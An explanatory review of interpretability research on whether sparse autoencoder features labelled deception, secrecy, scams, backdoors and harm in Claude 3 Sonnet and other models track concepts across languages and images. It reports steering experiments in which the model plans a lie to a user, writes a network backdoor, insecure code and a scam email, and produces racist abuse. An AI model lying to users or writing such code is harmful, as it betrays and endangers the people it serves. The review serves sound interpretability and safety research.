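# Do sparse autoencoder features for harm and deception respond to the same concept across languages and images?

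## What a dictionary feature is and what its activation can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct a larger network's internal activity from a few entries in a very large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built such dictionaries for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They reported features that respond to the same idea in several languages (cross-lingual sharing) and in both text and images (cross-modal sharing). Some features in these dictionaries have labels such as deception, secrecy or biological weapons.

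A feature that fires on both a Korean sentence and a photograph is not tied to one English word. But a feature labelled "deception" may respond only to the subject of deception, in whatever form it appears, so its firing doesn't by itself show that the model recognizes that something is wrong. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know how a feature is formed and how it got its label.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. Halfway through the model, a token's vector is roughly the sum of what the earlier layers have added, including information from earlier tokens.

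Most single neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, are hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 neurons by hand and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it stores each concept as a direction in the space of activity, and these directions overlap slightly. This is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts.

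### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. In the notation of Templeton and colleagues, slightly condensed, $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual-stream vector on one token, rescaled so that its average squared length equals the number of dimensions, $D$. The encoder computes a strength for each of $F$ features:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max\left(0,\; b_i^{enc} + W_i^{enc} \cdot \mathbf{x}\right)$$

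Here $W_i^{enc}$ is the encoder's row of weights for feature $i$, and $b_i^{enc}$ is a learned offset, or bias. The maximum with zero, which programmers call ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, W_i^{dec} + b^{dec}$$

The decoder column $W_i^{dec}$ gives the direction of feature $i$, and $b^{dec}$ is another learned bias. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

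$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert W_i^{dec} \rVert\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over tokens, and the double bars for the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of the decoder column because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or which features are active.

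As an example, a dictionary in two dimensions has three entries with directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$ for "lying", $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for "cooking" and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for "bridges". The biases are zero and each encoder row equals its decoder column. For a token with $\mathbf{x} = (2.0, 0.2)$, the encoder gives 2.0 for "lying" and negative values for the other two, which ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is $(2.0, 0)$, the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would give the same reconstruction with a penalty of $5\lambda$, so the sparsity term favours the solution with one active entry.

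A single coordinate is also hard to interpret in this example, because a first coordinate of −1 could come from "cooking" at strength 2 or from "bridges" at strength 2. Overlap between the directions makes the encoder inaccurate when several are active. If "lying" and "cooking" are both present at strength 1, the vector is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the encoder returns 0.5 for each instead of 1. Packing many directions into a small space therefore works only if few of them are active at once. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which have between one million and 34 million entries, fewer than 300 are active on an average token.

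Many later SAEs replace the penalty with other ways of keeping features off. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU, which keeps features above learned thresholds.

### Where the labels come from

This training doesn't label the dictionary's features, so somebody has to look at what activates each one. Templeton and colleagues ran two public text collections through the model and found the passages that activated each feature most strongly, showing examples from the top 20. They chose the image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Claude itself wrote most of the labels on their long list of safety-related features.

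Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline in which language models write and score the labels. In one common test, a model receives a label and some new passages and has to pick the passages on which the feature fires. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Later results for classifiers that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones also use AUROC.

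A label that comes out of this process is a hypothesis, and some are badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature previously labelled "third-person singular verbs". Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but the word "Hates" in film titles did. Even an accurate label may apply to more than one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that human experts had annotated in two small models and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. So what is called "the deception feature" of a model may well be several features that behave differently.

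A high label score is also weak evidence of what a feature represents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and in many settings got scores close to those from trained models. Features from the random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models fired on more varied tokens. A feature can therefore score well even if it only detects a single word. In a related test on trained models, Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values, and the label score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

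The remedy is to test a label against competing labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automate this with an AI agent that proposes competing labels for a feature and writes prompts on which they predict different results. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes instructions for judging features, which require evidence close to the tokens where the feature peaks. This guards against a label that describes the surrounding passage instead of the feature.

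### Specificity and sensitivity

A researcher who labels a feature claims both that the concept is present when the feature fires and that the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues call the first property specificity (a statistician would say precision), and the second is sensitivity. Specificity is easier to check because the researcher can start from passages where the feature is already active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade such passages from 0 to 3 for how well they fit the label. For the four simple features they tested this way, passages with strong activations fit the label well, and passages with weak activations fit it less well. They had more trouble testing sensitivity because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

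In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, without any label, asked for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of 0.9 or more, 82 fired on half the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations don't seem to explain the failures. Human raters who did not know which passage was which called 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine activating passages. Most well-labelled features passed, but the method had already filtered out nearly four-fifths of the features sampled, which may have been the more complicated ones.

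One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty is lower when the general feature stays off whenever the specific one is on. A general "harmful requests" feature could likewise fail to activate on requests about bomb-making if the dictionary has a separate feature for them. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow.

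If a feature fires on an English sentence but not on its Vietnamese translation, the model may still represent both in the same way, with another dictionary feature covering the Vietnamese. If the feature fires on translations into ten languages, that is evidence of its sensitivity. Measuring its specificity requires testing it on harmless sentences as well.

### How a picture reaches a text feature

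*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual vision-language model as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for word tokens, and the language model processes them together with the text. Inside the language model, each image vector has a residual stream, just as each word token does, so a researcher can run an SAE on it even if the SAE was trained only on text.

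Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, did this with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained only a linear map between the vision encoder and the language model, leaving both unchanged, and placed 256 image vectors ahead of the user's text. Then they applied SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on text. In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed the image vectors poorly, and few of the active features had labels that fitted the picture. The match improved with depth and levelled off around layer 18 of 26.

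That pattern does not hold in all such models. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) saw no comparable convergence in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B until they added a term to the projector's training that pushed image vectors towards what the text SAE could reconstruct. When a text feature does not activate on a photograph, the cause may therefore be the layer or the model rather than a missing concept.

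### Probes, directions and steering

Much of the later evidence on harm comes from probes and directions rather than SAE features. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity using labeled examples. Researchers can compute a harmfulness direction by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average activity on harmful ones. In both methods, researchers choose the concept and the examples first, whereas an SAE learns its features first and researchers name them afterward. What a probe or direction tracks depends heavily on which harmless examples the researchers used.

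Steering means raising or lowering a feature or direction while the model runs, to see how the output changes. It tests whether a feature affects what the model does next, since a feature could in principle respond reliably to something without having any such effect. Templeton and colleagues steered by holding one feature at a chosen value in the SAE's reconstruction, adding back the part of the activity that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and running the later layers on the result.

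### Four things a "deception" feature might track

A feature labelled "deception" might respond to a word, a topic, an instance of deceiving, or a judgement that the deceiving is wrong.

A feature can respond to a word or to a topic. A feature for the word "deception" fires on "Deception Island is a volcano off Antarctica", while a feature for the topic of deception fires on "Con artists win a victim's trust before they ask for money". A feature that responds across languages can still be a word feature. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, and it is separate from the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

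A feature may respond to lying as a topic or to instances of lying. A topic feature fires on "The seminar covered the psychology of lying" and quite possibly also on "He knew the brakes had failed and told the buyer they were fine". An instance feature should fire only on the second sentence, even though it doesn't mention lying. The instance may also be in the model's own answer instead of in text it reads, and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

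Two sentences about deception illustrate the last difference: "He told the buyer the brakes were fine, to get the sale" and "He told his sister the party was off, to keep the surprise". An instance feature fires on both, whereas a feature that tracked a judgement of wrongness would fire only on the first.

A topic feature for a harm responds whenever the subject is present, even if no one does or asks for anything wrong. A wrongdoing feature responds to wrongful acts or requests but not to harmless material about the same subject. It is rarely possible to tell from a feature's label which kind it is. The list for Claude 3 Sonnet includes features for the word "vulnerability", discussion of backdoors in code, and people "lying about what they have done". None of the ten labels listed under deception and social manipulation describes the deception as wrong.

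Even the word "deception" means different things in different studies. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used features from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what a layer component computes instead of reconstructing its activity. They told a model to keep a word hidden, asked it for the word, and counted a refusal to reveal it as deceptive. They searched for features starting from words such as "private" and "hidden". Turning down the ten most frequent "deception features" made the model reveal the word every time, so the features do affect behaviour. But keeping a secret on instruction is closer to confidentiality than to lying, and the two most influential features are labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information". Lim and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a deception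 feature.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied outright lies. Their models played a hidden-role game in which lying about one's side was the way to win. Gemma Scope features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The game is full of hidden identities and suspicion, so a feature that tracks the topic of deception would also be expected to fire. The inactivity is therefore weak evidence that these features respond to the topic rather than to acts of deception. It could equally well result from low sensitivity or mistaken labels, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary.

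## What the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet tested

Templeton and colleagues published their study in May 2024, and a preprint version followed in May 2026. They studied the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream of a single layer halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary did not activate over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity at that layer, so the features may miss up to 35% of it.

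The sparse autoencoders were trained on text that resembled part of the model's own training data, but included no images and no conversations between a user and the assistant. A feature that fires on a photograph is therefore responding to a kind of input that was absent from their training. The missing conversations matter more for deception, because any lie Claude tells a user would occur in a conversation, and the autoencoders had no examples of those from which to form features.

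The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it occurs in the training text. They estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features, so a rare kind of fraud may have no feature. Larger dictionaries also split concepts. The smallest dictionary has one San Francisco feature, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, so a common kind of fraud may have several features.

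### One landmark in six languages

Templeton and colleagues state that many of their features respond to the same concept across languages. Anthropic described features for cities, people and chemical elements as both multilingual and multimodal when it announced the study. The study's evidence for human languages is much narrower, and most of it concerns the Golden Gate Bridge.

The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and ranked the features by their average activation over each sentence. The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first in all six languages. They had deleted any English in parentheses. Such articles often give the English name there, and the feature could otherwise have been responding to that alone. Shared spelling can't explain the result either. The Chinese, Russian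 and Vietnamese names translate the words "golden gate", while the Japanese, Korean and Greek sentences open by transcribing the sound of the English name.

Templeton and colleagues call this a basic check of sensitivity and leave further analysis to future work. They don't report whether the feature stays inactive on related text in the same languages, such as a Greek sentence about another suspension bridge or a Korean one about San Francisco's cable cars. On its own, the result would also fit a feature for San Francisco's sights in general. Their specificity scores make that unlikely, at least where the feature fires strongly.

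The label fits this feature much less well when the feature fires weakly. According to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reading from June 2024, the passage behind a median activation is irrelevant to the bridge by the study's own scoring, and less than a tenth of activations are strong (a figure read off the graph by eye). Templeton and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism by noting that they expect very weak activations to mean little and that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. The criticism doesn't undermine the Wikipedia result, because the feature outranked every other feature on those sentences. But a report that a feature fired is worth little unless it also gives the strength of the activation.

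Besides the feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, the study describes one for that word inside the names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke". Results for programming languages were more mixed. Features for Python syntax also responded somewhat to Java, a similar language, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues suspected that more abstract features would respond to more programming languages, and they had found one example, a feature for errors in code.

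None of this evidence concerns deception, fraud, weapons or any other harm. The main text and appendices contain no translated examples for any of the deception features.

### Pictures, and why the searches needed negative examples

Four simple features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, fired on relevant images as well as text. This is surprising because the sparse autoencoder was trained on text, and Kravets and colleagues found that some models don't behave this way.

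Going from a picture to its features was harder. Templeton and colleagues found that some features fired strongly on many images regardless of what the images showed, so they could have learned little about bridges from a list of the strongest features on a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. They therefore also ran a picture of the singer Taylor Swift through the model and discarded every feature that was active on both images. Of the features that remained, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge was the strongest, followed by two for places in San Francisco and the city's phone numbers, and one for descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

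A negative example removes only the features it shares with the target. A picture of a singer has little in common with a photograph of a suspension bridge except that both are images, so this comparison removes the features that respond to images in general. Features for red steel, water or famous sights would remain. That is good enough for finding a landmark, but a harm needs a much closer comparison to show whether the feature responds to the harm or to the objects that usually go with it.

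Two features related to harm responded to images as well as text. One fires on security vulnerabilities in code, and it also fired on images of people bypassing security measures. The other fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also fired on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (devices or programs that secretly record what someone types) and jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. A necklace and malicious code have no visible property in common, so the backdoor feature must respond to something fairly abstract.

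The feature could be abstract but unrelated to wrongdoing. A USB drive in a pendant, for example, is a novelty gift. The images fit "something concealed inside an ordinary object" at least as well as they fit "a betrayal of someone's trust". Distinguishing between these would require pictures of innocent concealment, such as a wildlife camera in the undergrowth, and pictures of the same equipment in plain view. A similar test for the vulnerability feature could use a picture of a locksmith opening a door for its owner. Templeton and colleagues report no such controls.

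"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports no failures. The researchers chose their image examples by hand and had a tool for finding the images that activated a feature most strongly. This is a sensible way to explore a feature, but it only produces a list of images that activate it. It doesn't show how many pictures of hidden cameras failed to activate the backdoor feature, or how many pictures of something else activated it.

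### What the deception and harm features fire on

The evidence for the features closest to deception consists of English passages and, in some cases, a steering experiment. Even the passages that activate a feature most strongly are often more ordinary than its label suggests.

The secrecy feature activates on text about "black ops" and about bloodshed that must stay hidden. It also activates on text saying that a man could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym. An anonymous gift isn't wrong, so on this evidence the feature responds to secrecy as a topic, whether good or bad.

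The feature for influence and manipulation is similar. One of its top passages describes people who have become adept at getting into other people's heads. Others are mostly about ingratiation, though some are about cooking. They include advice on staying visible to a boss while working from home, a tip about getting back on a superior's good side, and the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach.

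Shared wording partly explains the responses of a feature for biding one's time and hiding one's strength. Three of its five printed passages contain "bide" or "biding". In one of the others, a man holds his peace for nearly ten years, and in the other, people whose army is too weak decide to put up with a humiliation. The feature can therefore respond without those words, but it doesn't seem to distinguish a plot from patience.

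The scam-email feature fires on several kinds of text. Some passages look like scam emails, with a barrister to contact and an enormous sum to transfer. In another, someone in a chat says a message looks a bit "spammy". One passage, in which an early bitcoin adopter addresses "Sir/Madam" in the middle of an online discussion, reads like a parody, which would have the vocabulary and style of a scam without cheating anyone.

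The main text labels one feature "Developing biological weapons", but the appendix labels the same feature "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". Only the first label describes wrongdoing, since a public-health official might also discuss the threat. The second label fits the printed passages better, because they mostly describe why such weapons are attractive to attackers and hard to detect.

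Finally, a general harm feature fires on texts describing drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Templeton and colleagues omitted links to its passages because of their content. Because the feature covers so many different harms, it could plausibly represent something like "this is bad", or just unpleasant subjects in general.

The table lists the main features and the tests that Templeton and colleagues report for each. A dash means they report none. Figures such as 5× are multiples of the feature's highest activation in the dictionary's training data.

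| Feature | Other human languages | Images | Comparison with similar material | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | Fired in all six shown | Fired | Unrelated picture, to filter the image search | At 10×, the model calls itself the bridge |
| Code error | – | – | Silent on the same typo in English prose | At 3×, the model invents an error message |
| Unsafe code | – | People bypassing security measures | Secure code, used in finding the feature | At 5×, the model writes insecure code |
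| Backdoors | – | Hidden cameras and recorders, keylogger advertisements, USB jewellery | – | The model writes a backdoor |
| Secrecy | – | – | – | At 5×, the model plans to lie |
| Influence and manipulation | – | – | – | General statement only |
| Treacherous turns | – | – | – | General statement only |
| Biding time | – | – | – | General statement only |
| Scam emails | – | – | – | At 10×, the model writes a scam email |
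| Biological weapons | – | – | – | – |
| General harm | – | – | – | Estimated to favour refusal |

Templeton and colleagues may well have tested some of the deception features against negative prompts, even where the comparison column is empty. They say they often used such prompts when searching for features, and kept only features that did not activate on them. But they don't print the prompts, so a reader can't tell whether they were unrelated texts about the weather or harmless texts about secrets.

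### Signs of more than vocabulary

The most thoroughly tested of these features responds to errors in code and has nothing to do with morality. It fired on a short Python function in which someone had typed "rihgt" for the variable "right". Templeton and colleagues found that it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. To check whether it simply detected typos, they put "rihgt" into walking directions in English, and it did not fire. It also fired on code without a typo, such as division by zero, a request to repeat a word minus one times, and an assertion that 1 equals 2.

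This is convincing because the feature responded to the misspelled word in the code, where it breaks the program, but not to the same misspelling in the directions, where any reader will correct it. A list of words could not produce that pattern. Templeton and colleagues add that the feature probably doesn't cover every kind of error, and that many other features may represent different kinds.

The same design would work for harm. One would write pairs of passages with the same people, objects and vocabulary, where something wrong happens in only one of each pair, and see which passages activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues found the unsafe-code feature in a similar way, by fitting a simple classifier to feature activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. They describe no comparable set for lies, scams or betrayals.

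Among the deception features, the one for treacherous turns shows the strongest evidence of responding to more than particular words. Its top passages include a company that pulls a bait-and-switch when it buys another, an online platform that adds advertisements once it is dominant, and a prosecutor who may go back on a promise after the accused admits the charges. In another, a speaker worries that a woman will leave as soon as things go her way. These passages share almost no vocabulary, and none is about an AI system, although "treacherous turn" is a term from writing about AI risk. They share a sequence of events in which someone behaves well until they have what they need and then stops. The appendix describes the feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event".

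Recognizing that sequence across business, law and private life takes a good deal of understanding of what people are doing, but it doesn't require judging that they are doing wrong. Someone throwing a surprise party also hides a true goal and reveals it when the guests arrive. If the feature fires on that too, it tracks a kind of plot rather than wrongdoing. Templeton and colleagues report no such example, and all the passages they print are in English.

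### Talk of a wrong and the wrong itself

Templeton and colleagues often found that one feature responded both to abstract discussion of something and to concrete instances of it. For example, a feature for security vulnerabilities fired on both prose about vulnerabilities and vulnerable code.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" presents features that respond to both discussion and instances of a concept as a reason for optimism about safety. Nobody can collect examples of every harmful thing a future model might do, but text discussing such things is plentiful. If features learned from that text also fire on instances, a dictionary trained on it might catch an instance that nobody had foreseen. The paper also cites the transfer to images as encouraging, because it shows features working on inputs far from their training data. It describes both observations as very preliminary.

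A feature that fires on both discussion of a wrong and the wrong itself is difficult to use for detecting wrongdoing, because its firing alone doesn't show which is present. A monitor using such a feature would raise an alarm when a model inserts a vulnerability into a program, and also when it teaches a class on how to avoid vulnerabilities. The strength of the activation might distinguish the two cases, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

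The vulnerability example also suggests that a feature can respond to both a topic and instances of it. The feature apparently separates vulnerable code from secure code, as an instance feature should, but in prose it fires on discussion of vulnerabilities. Whether the deception features behave this way is an open question. A lying feature that did would fire both on a seminar about the psychology of lying and on the seller who lies about his brakes, and a researcher who had tested only one kind of text would misunderstand it.

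### What the steering experiments add

A feature can fire strongly but have little effect on the model's output. On two short prompts, Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature and measured how much the model's next word changed. The size of the change correlated at only 0.12 with how strongly the feature was firing. All the language and image results above measure firing, so they don't show whether the features have any effect on the output.

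Steering the code features had roughly the effects one would expect from their labels. Raising the code-error feature made the model report an error in a program that had none, and lowering it made the model predict a faulty program's output as if the fault weren't there. With the unsafe-code feature at five times its maximum, the model wrote code that set aside one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic buffer overflow vulnerability, and failed to release the memory afterwards. With the backdoor feature raised, it wrote a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input there, with a variable named "socket_backdoor".

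More worryingly, when the secrecy feature was raised, the model wrote a plan in its reasoning scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. So a feature whose top passages include anonymous giving can push the model towards deceiving someone. This is consistent with a topic feature, because strongly activating the topic of secrecy may well lead the model to produce a secretive character. Templeton and colleagues say that the other features in this group, including those for manipulation and treacherous turns, also seem to produce matching behaviour, but they show this only for secrecy.

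In the scam-email experiment, a user asked for an email asking someone to send money. The model refused and mentioned fraud, although the request could have been innocent. With the scam feature at ten times its maximum, the model wrote an urgent appeal for a million dollars. The feature therefore looks more like one for a genre of writing than one for the judgement that scams are wrong, since strengthening that judgement might have made the refusal firmer. Anthropic suggested that in normal use the feature helps Claude recognize such emails and warn people about them. Both interpretations could be true, since writing a scam and warning against one each require a representation of what scams look like.

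When a user asked how to synthesize methamphetamine, the model's reply began with "I", and Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each active feature contributed to the next word being "cannot". The general harm feature had the largest estimated contribution. This is the study's closest evidence of a harm feature leading the model to refuse. But a model that refuses whenever drug-making comes up would give the same result, and they didn't test a harmless question about methamphetamine for comparison. The contribution is also only a linear estimate of the effect of switching the feature off, although such estimates agreed well with the measured effects on the two short prompts (a correlation of about 0.81).

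In one experiment, Templeton and colleagues set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, and the model alternated between racist abuse and moral condemnation of itself for that abuse. They found this unnerving and thought it suggested a conflict of sorts inside the model. The alternation suggests that the condemnation came from somewhere other than the hatred feature, which was producing the abuse.

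The study also includes a small case study of an untrue statement by the model. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet said it had, which is impossible for a transformer while the word is still in its input. One of the features active just before the reply represents inner conflicts and dilemmas, and normally fires on people who are torn about something. Increasing its activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Increasing the activation of a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The study's most important omission is whether any of the features listed under deception were active just before the original reply. That reply may not have been a lie, since the model may simply have been wrong about its abilities.

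Much of the later evidence on harm comes from probes and directions, which did poorly in a side comparison here. For seven features that steered the model successfully, Templeton and colleagues also computed a direction from positive and negative examples. The direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases, but in the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy, only the feature worked. They used just one or two examples of each kind, and they say a direction might do as well or better with more data.

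### The study's cautions and what came after

Templeton and colleagues warn readers not to infer much from the existence of these features. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and lying in practice. A feature that fires on stories of deceit is evidence that the model knows about lies. Steering the model into a lie shows that it can lie, though under conditions that ordinary users cannot create. Neither shows that the model lies without steering. Anthropic likewise said that a feature for sycophantic praise means Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

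The researchers were not surprised to find these features. Claude's training data contain many stories about betrayal, yes-men and killer robots, so a model that predicts such text well should have features for these things. The researchers say the study does not show that any of the features are useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. They are more interested in when the features activate.

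Templeton and colleagues give an example of how easily one could misread an activation. When a user asks the model how it is or what is going on in its head, the most active features include one for an AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity, and another for people saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. These activations don't necessarily mean that the model is hostile or insincere. The researchers point out that the model might use the feature for harmful AI while explaining that its training has made it harmless. The feature for insincere replies could be active before the model answers, because people often answer "How are you?" insincerely.

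The researchers also named two ways their methods could mislead them, and said they had seen no evidence of either. A dictionary might divide up concepts such as dishonesty in a misleading way, and a feature's effects might differ from what its activating text suggests. Evidence of the second problem appeared within five months.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how steering 29 features from Claude 3 Sonnet affected its results on tests of social bias and general ability. One feature, for awareness of gender bias, is active on discussions of unequal numbers of men and women in various professions. As its steering factor went from −5 to 5, the gender-bias score rose by 10%, though the label might suggest it would fall. The age-bias score, which has no obvious connection to the feature, rose by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration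 more than a feature for immigration did (by 21.6% against 3.9%). Anthropic concluded that there is a "disconnect between feature activation context and resulting behavior". It also noted that automatic labels capture the topic of the text where a feature is active, but not necessarily the direction in which the feature pushes the model.

The follow-up had some positive results, including a neutrality feature that lowered bias scores on all nine dimensions of one test. But the model's general ability fell sharply when the steering factor went beyond 5 in either direction. If the original study used the same units, the scam-email result, at 10 times the maximum, comes from a range where the model no longer worked normally.

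Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic has not released the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, instead used public SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1, assuming that different models learn broadly similar features. They reproduced the basic results, finding interpretable features and steering with them, but the steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart. Claude's dictionaries have separate features for people deceiving others, people misleading others and people lying about what they have done. The same difficulty would make it hard to tell which of these, if any, responds to the deceit itself.

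## Features shared across languages

The Golden Gate Bridge check on Claude 3 Sonnet tested one feature on one sentence in six languages. Later studies measured how much of a model's activity on a text recurs when the model reads a translation.

### Measuring what two languages share

The simplest method is to list the features active on a sentence, list those active on its translation, and compare the lists. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one:

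$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an English sentence activates features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its Russian translation activates 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The two lists share three features out of seven distinct ones, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43, even though 60% of each list also appears in the other. The scores below can look low for the same reason.

A score also needs a baseline, because some features fire on almost any text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran 300 professionally translated sentences through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token. Mean overlap across the model's layers was 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, compared with 0.13 between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones. At one middle layer, Karne counted about 22 active features per text. At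 that count, the two scores would mean roughly 12 or 13 shared features for paraphrases and five for unrelated sentences.

Only part of the gap between 0.39 and a perfect 1.0 is due to language. Rewording a sentence within English lowered the overlap to 0.63. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so Karne could change only the script, which gave an overlap of 0.73. The same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic, gave 0.50.

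Even a feature that is active in many languages may have little to do with meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features most consistently active across six languages just before a model answered a problem. Several fired on the full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer. Using unrelated sentences as a baseline removes much of this effect, since they end in full stops too.

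A second method compares the directions of features instead of their activity. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors, $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v} / (\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert)$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It can detect similarities that the Jaccard index misses, such as when an English-only feature and a French-only feature have nearly the same direction. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) applied this measure to features for informal language. The directions of features that recurred across languages were much closer to one another than to those of 1,000 randomly chosen features, especially in the deeper of two layers.

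Neither measure shows whether the model uses the shared features. To test this, researchers steer the model with a feature they found in one language while it processes text in another, and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, combined overlap counts with interventions. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of two open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Llama's training text was more than 90% English, while Aya was built for 23 languages. The test sentences came from a public collection of grammatically annotated text in those 23 languages.

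Researchers trained a separate probe for each language and grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, to detect the concept from the model's activity. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential features. For the same concept, these lists overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was on the list for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

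To test how much the probes relied on these features, the researchers removed some of them. In Llama-3-8B, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the probes' performance to 61% on average, which is close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore relied mostly on a fairly small group of widely shared features.

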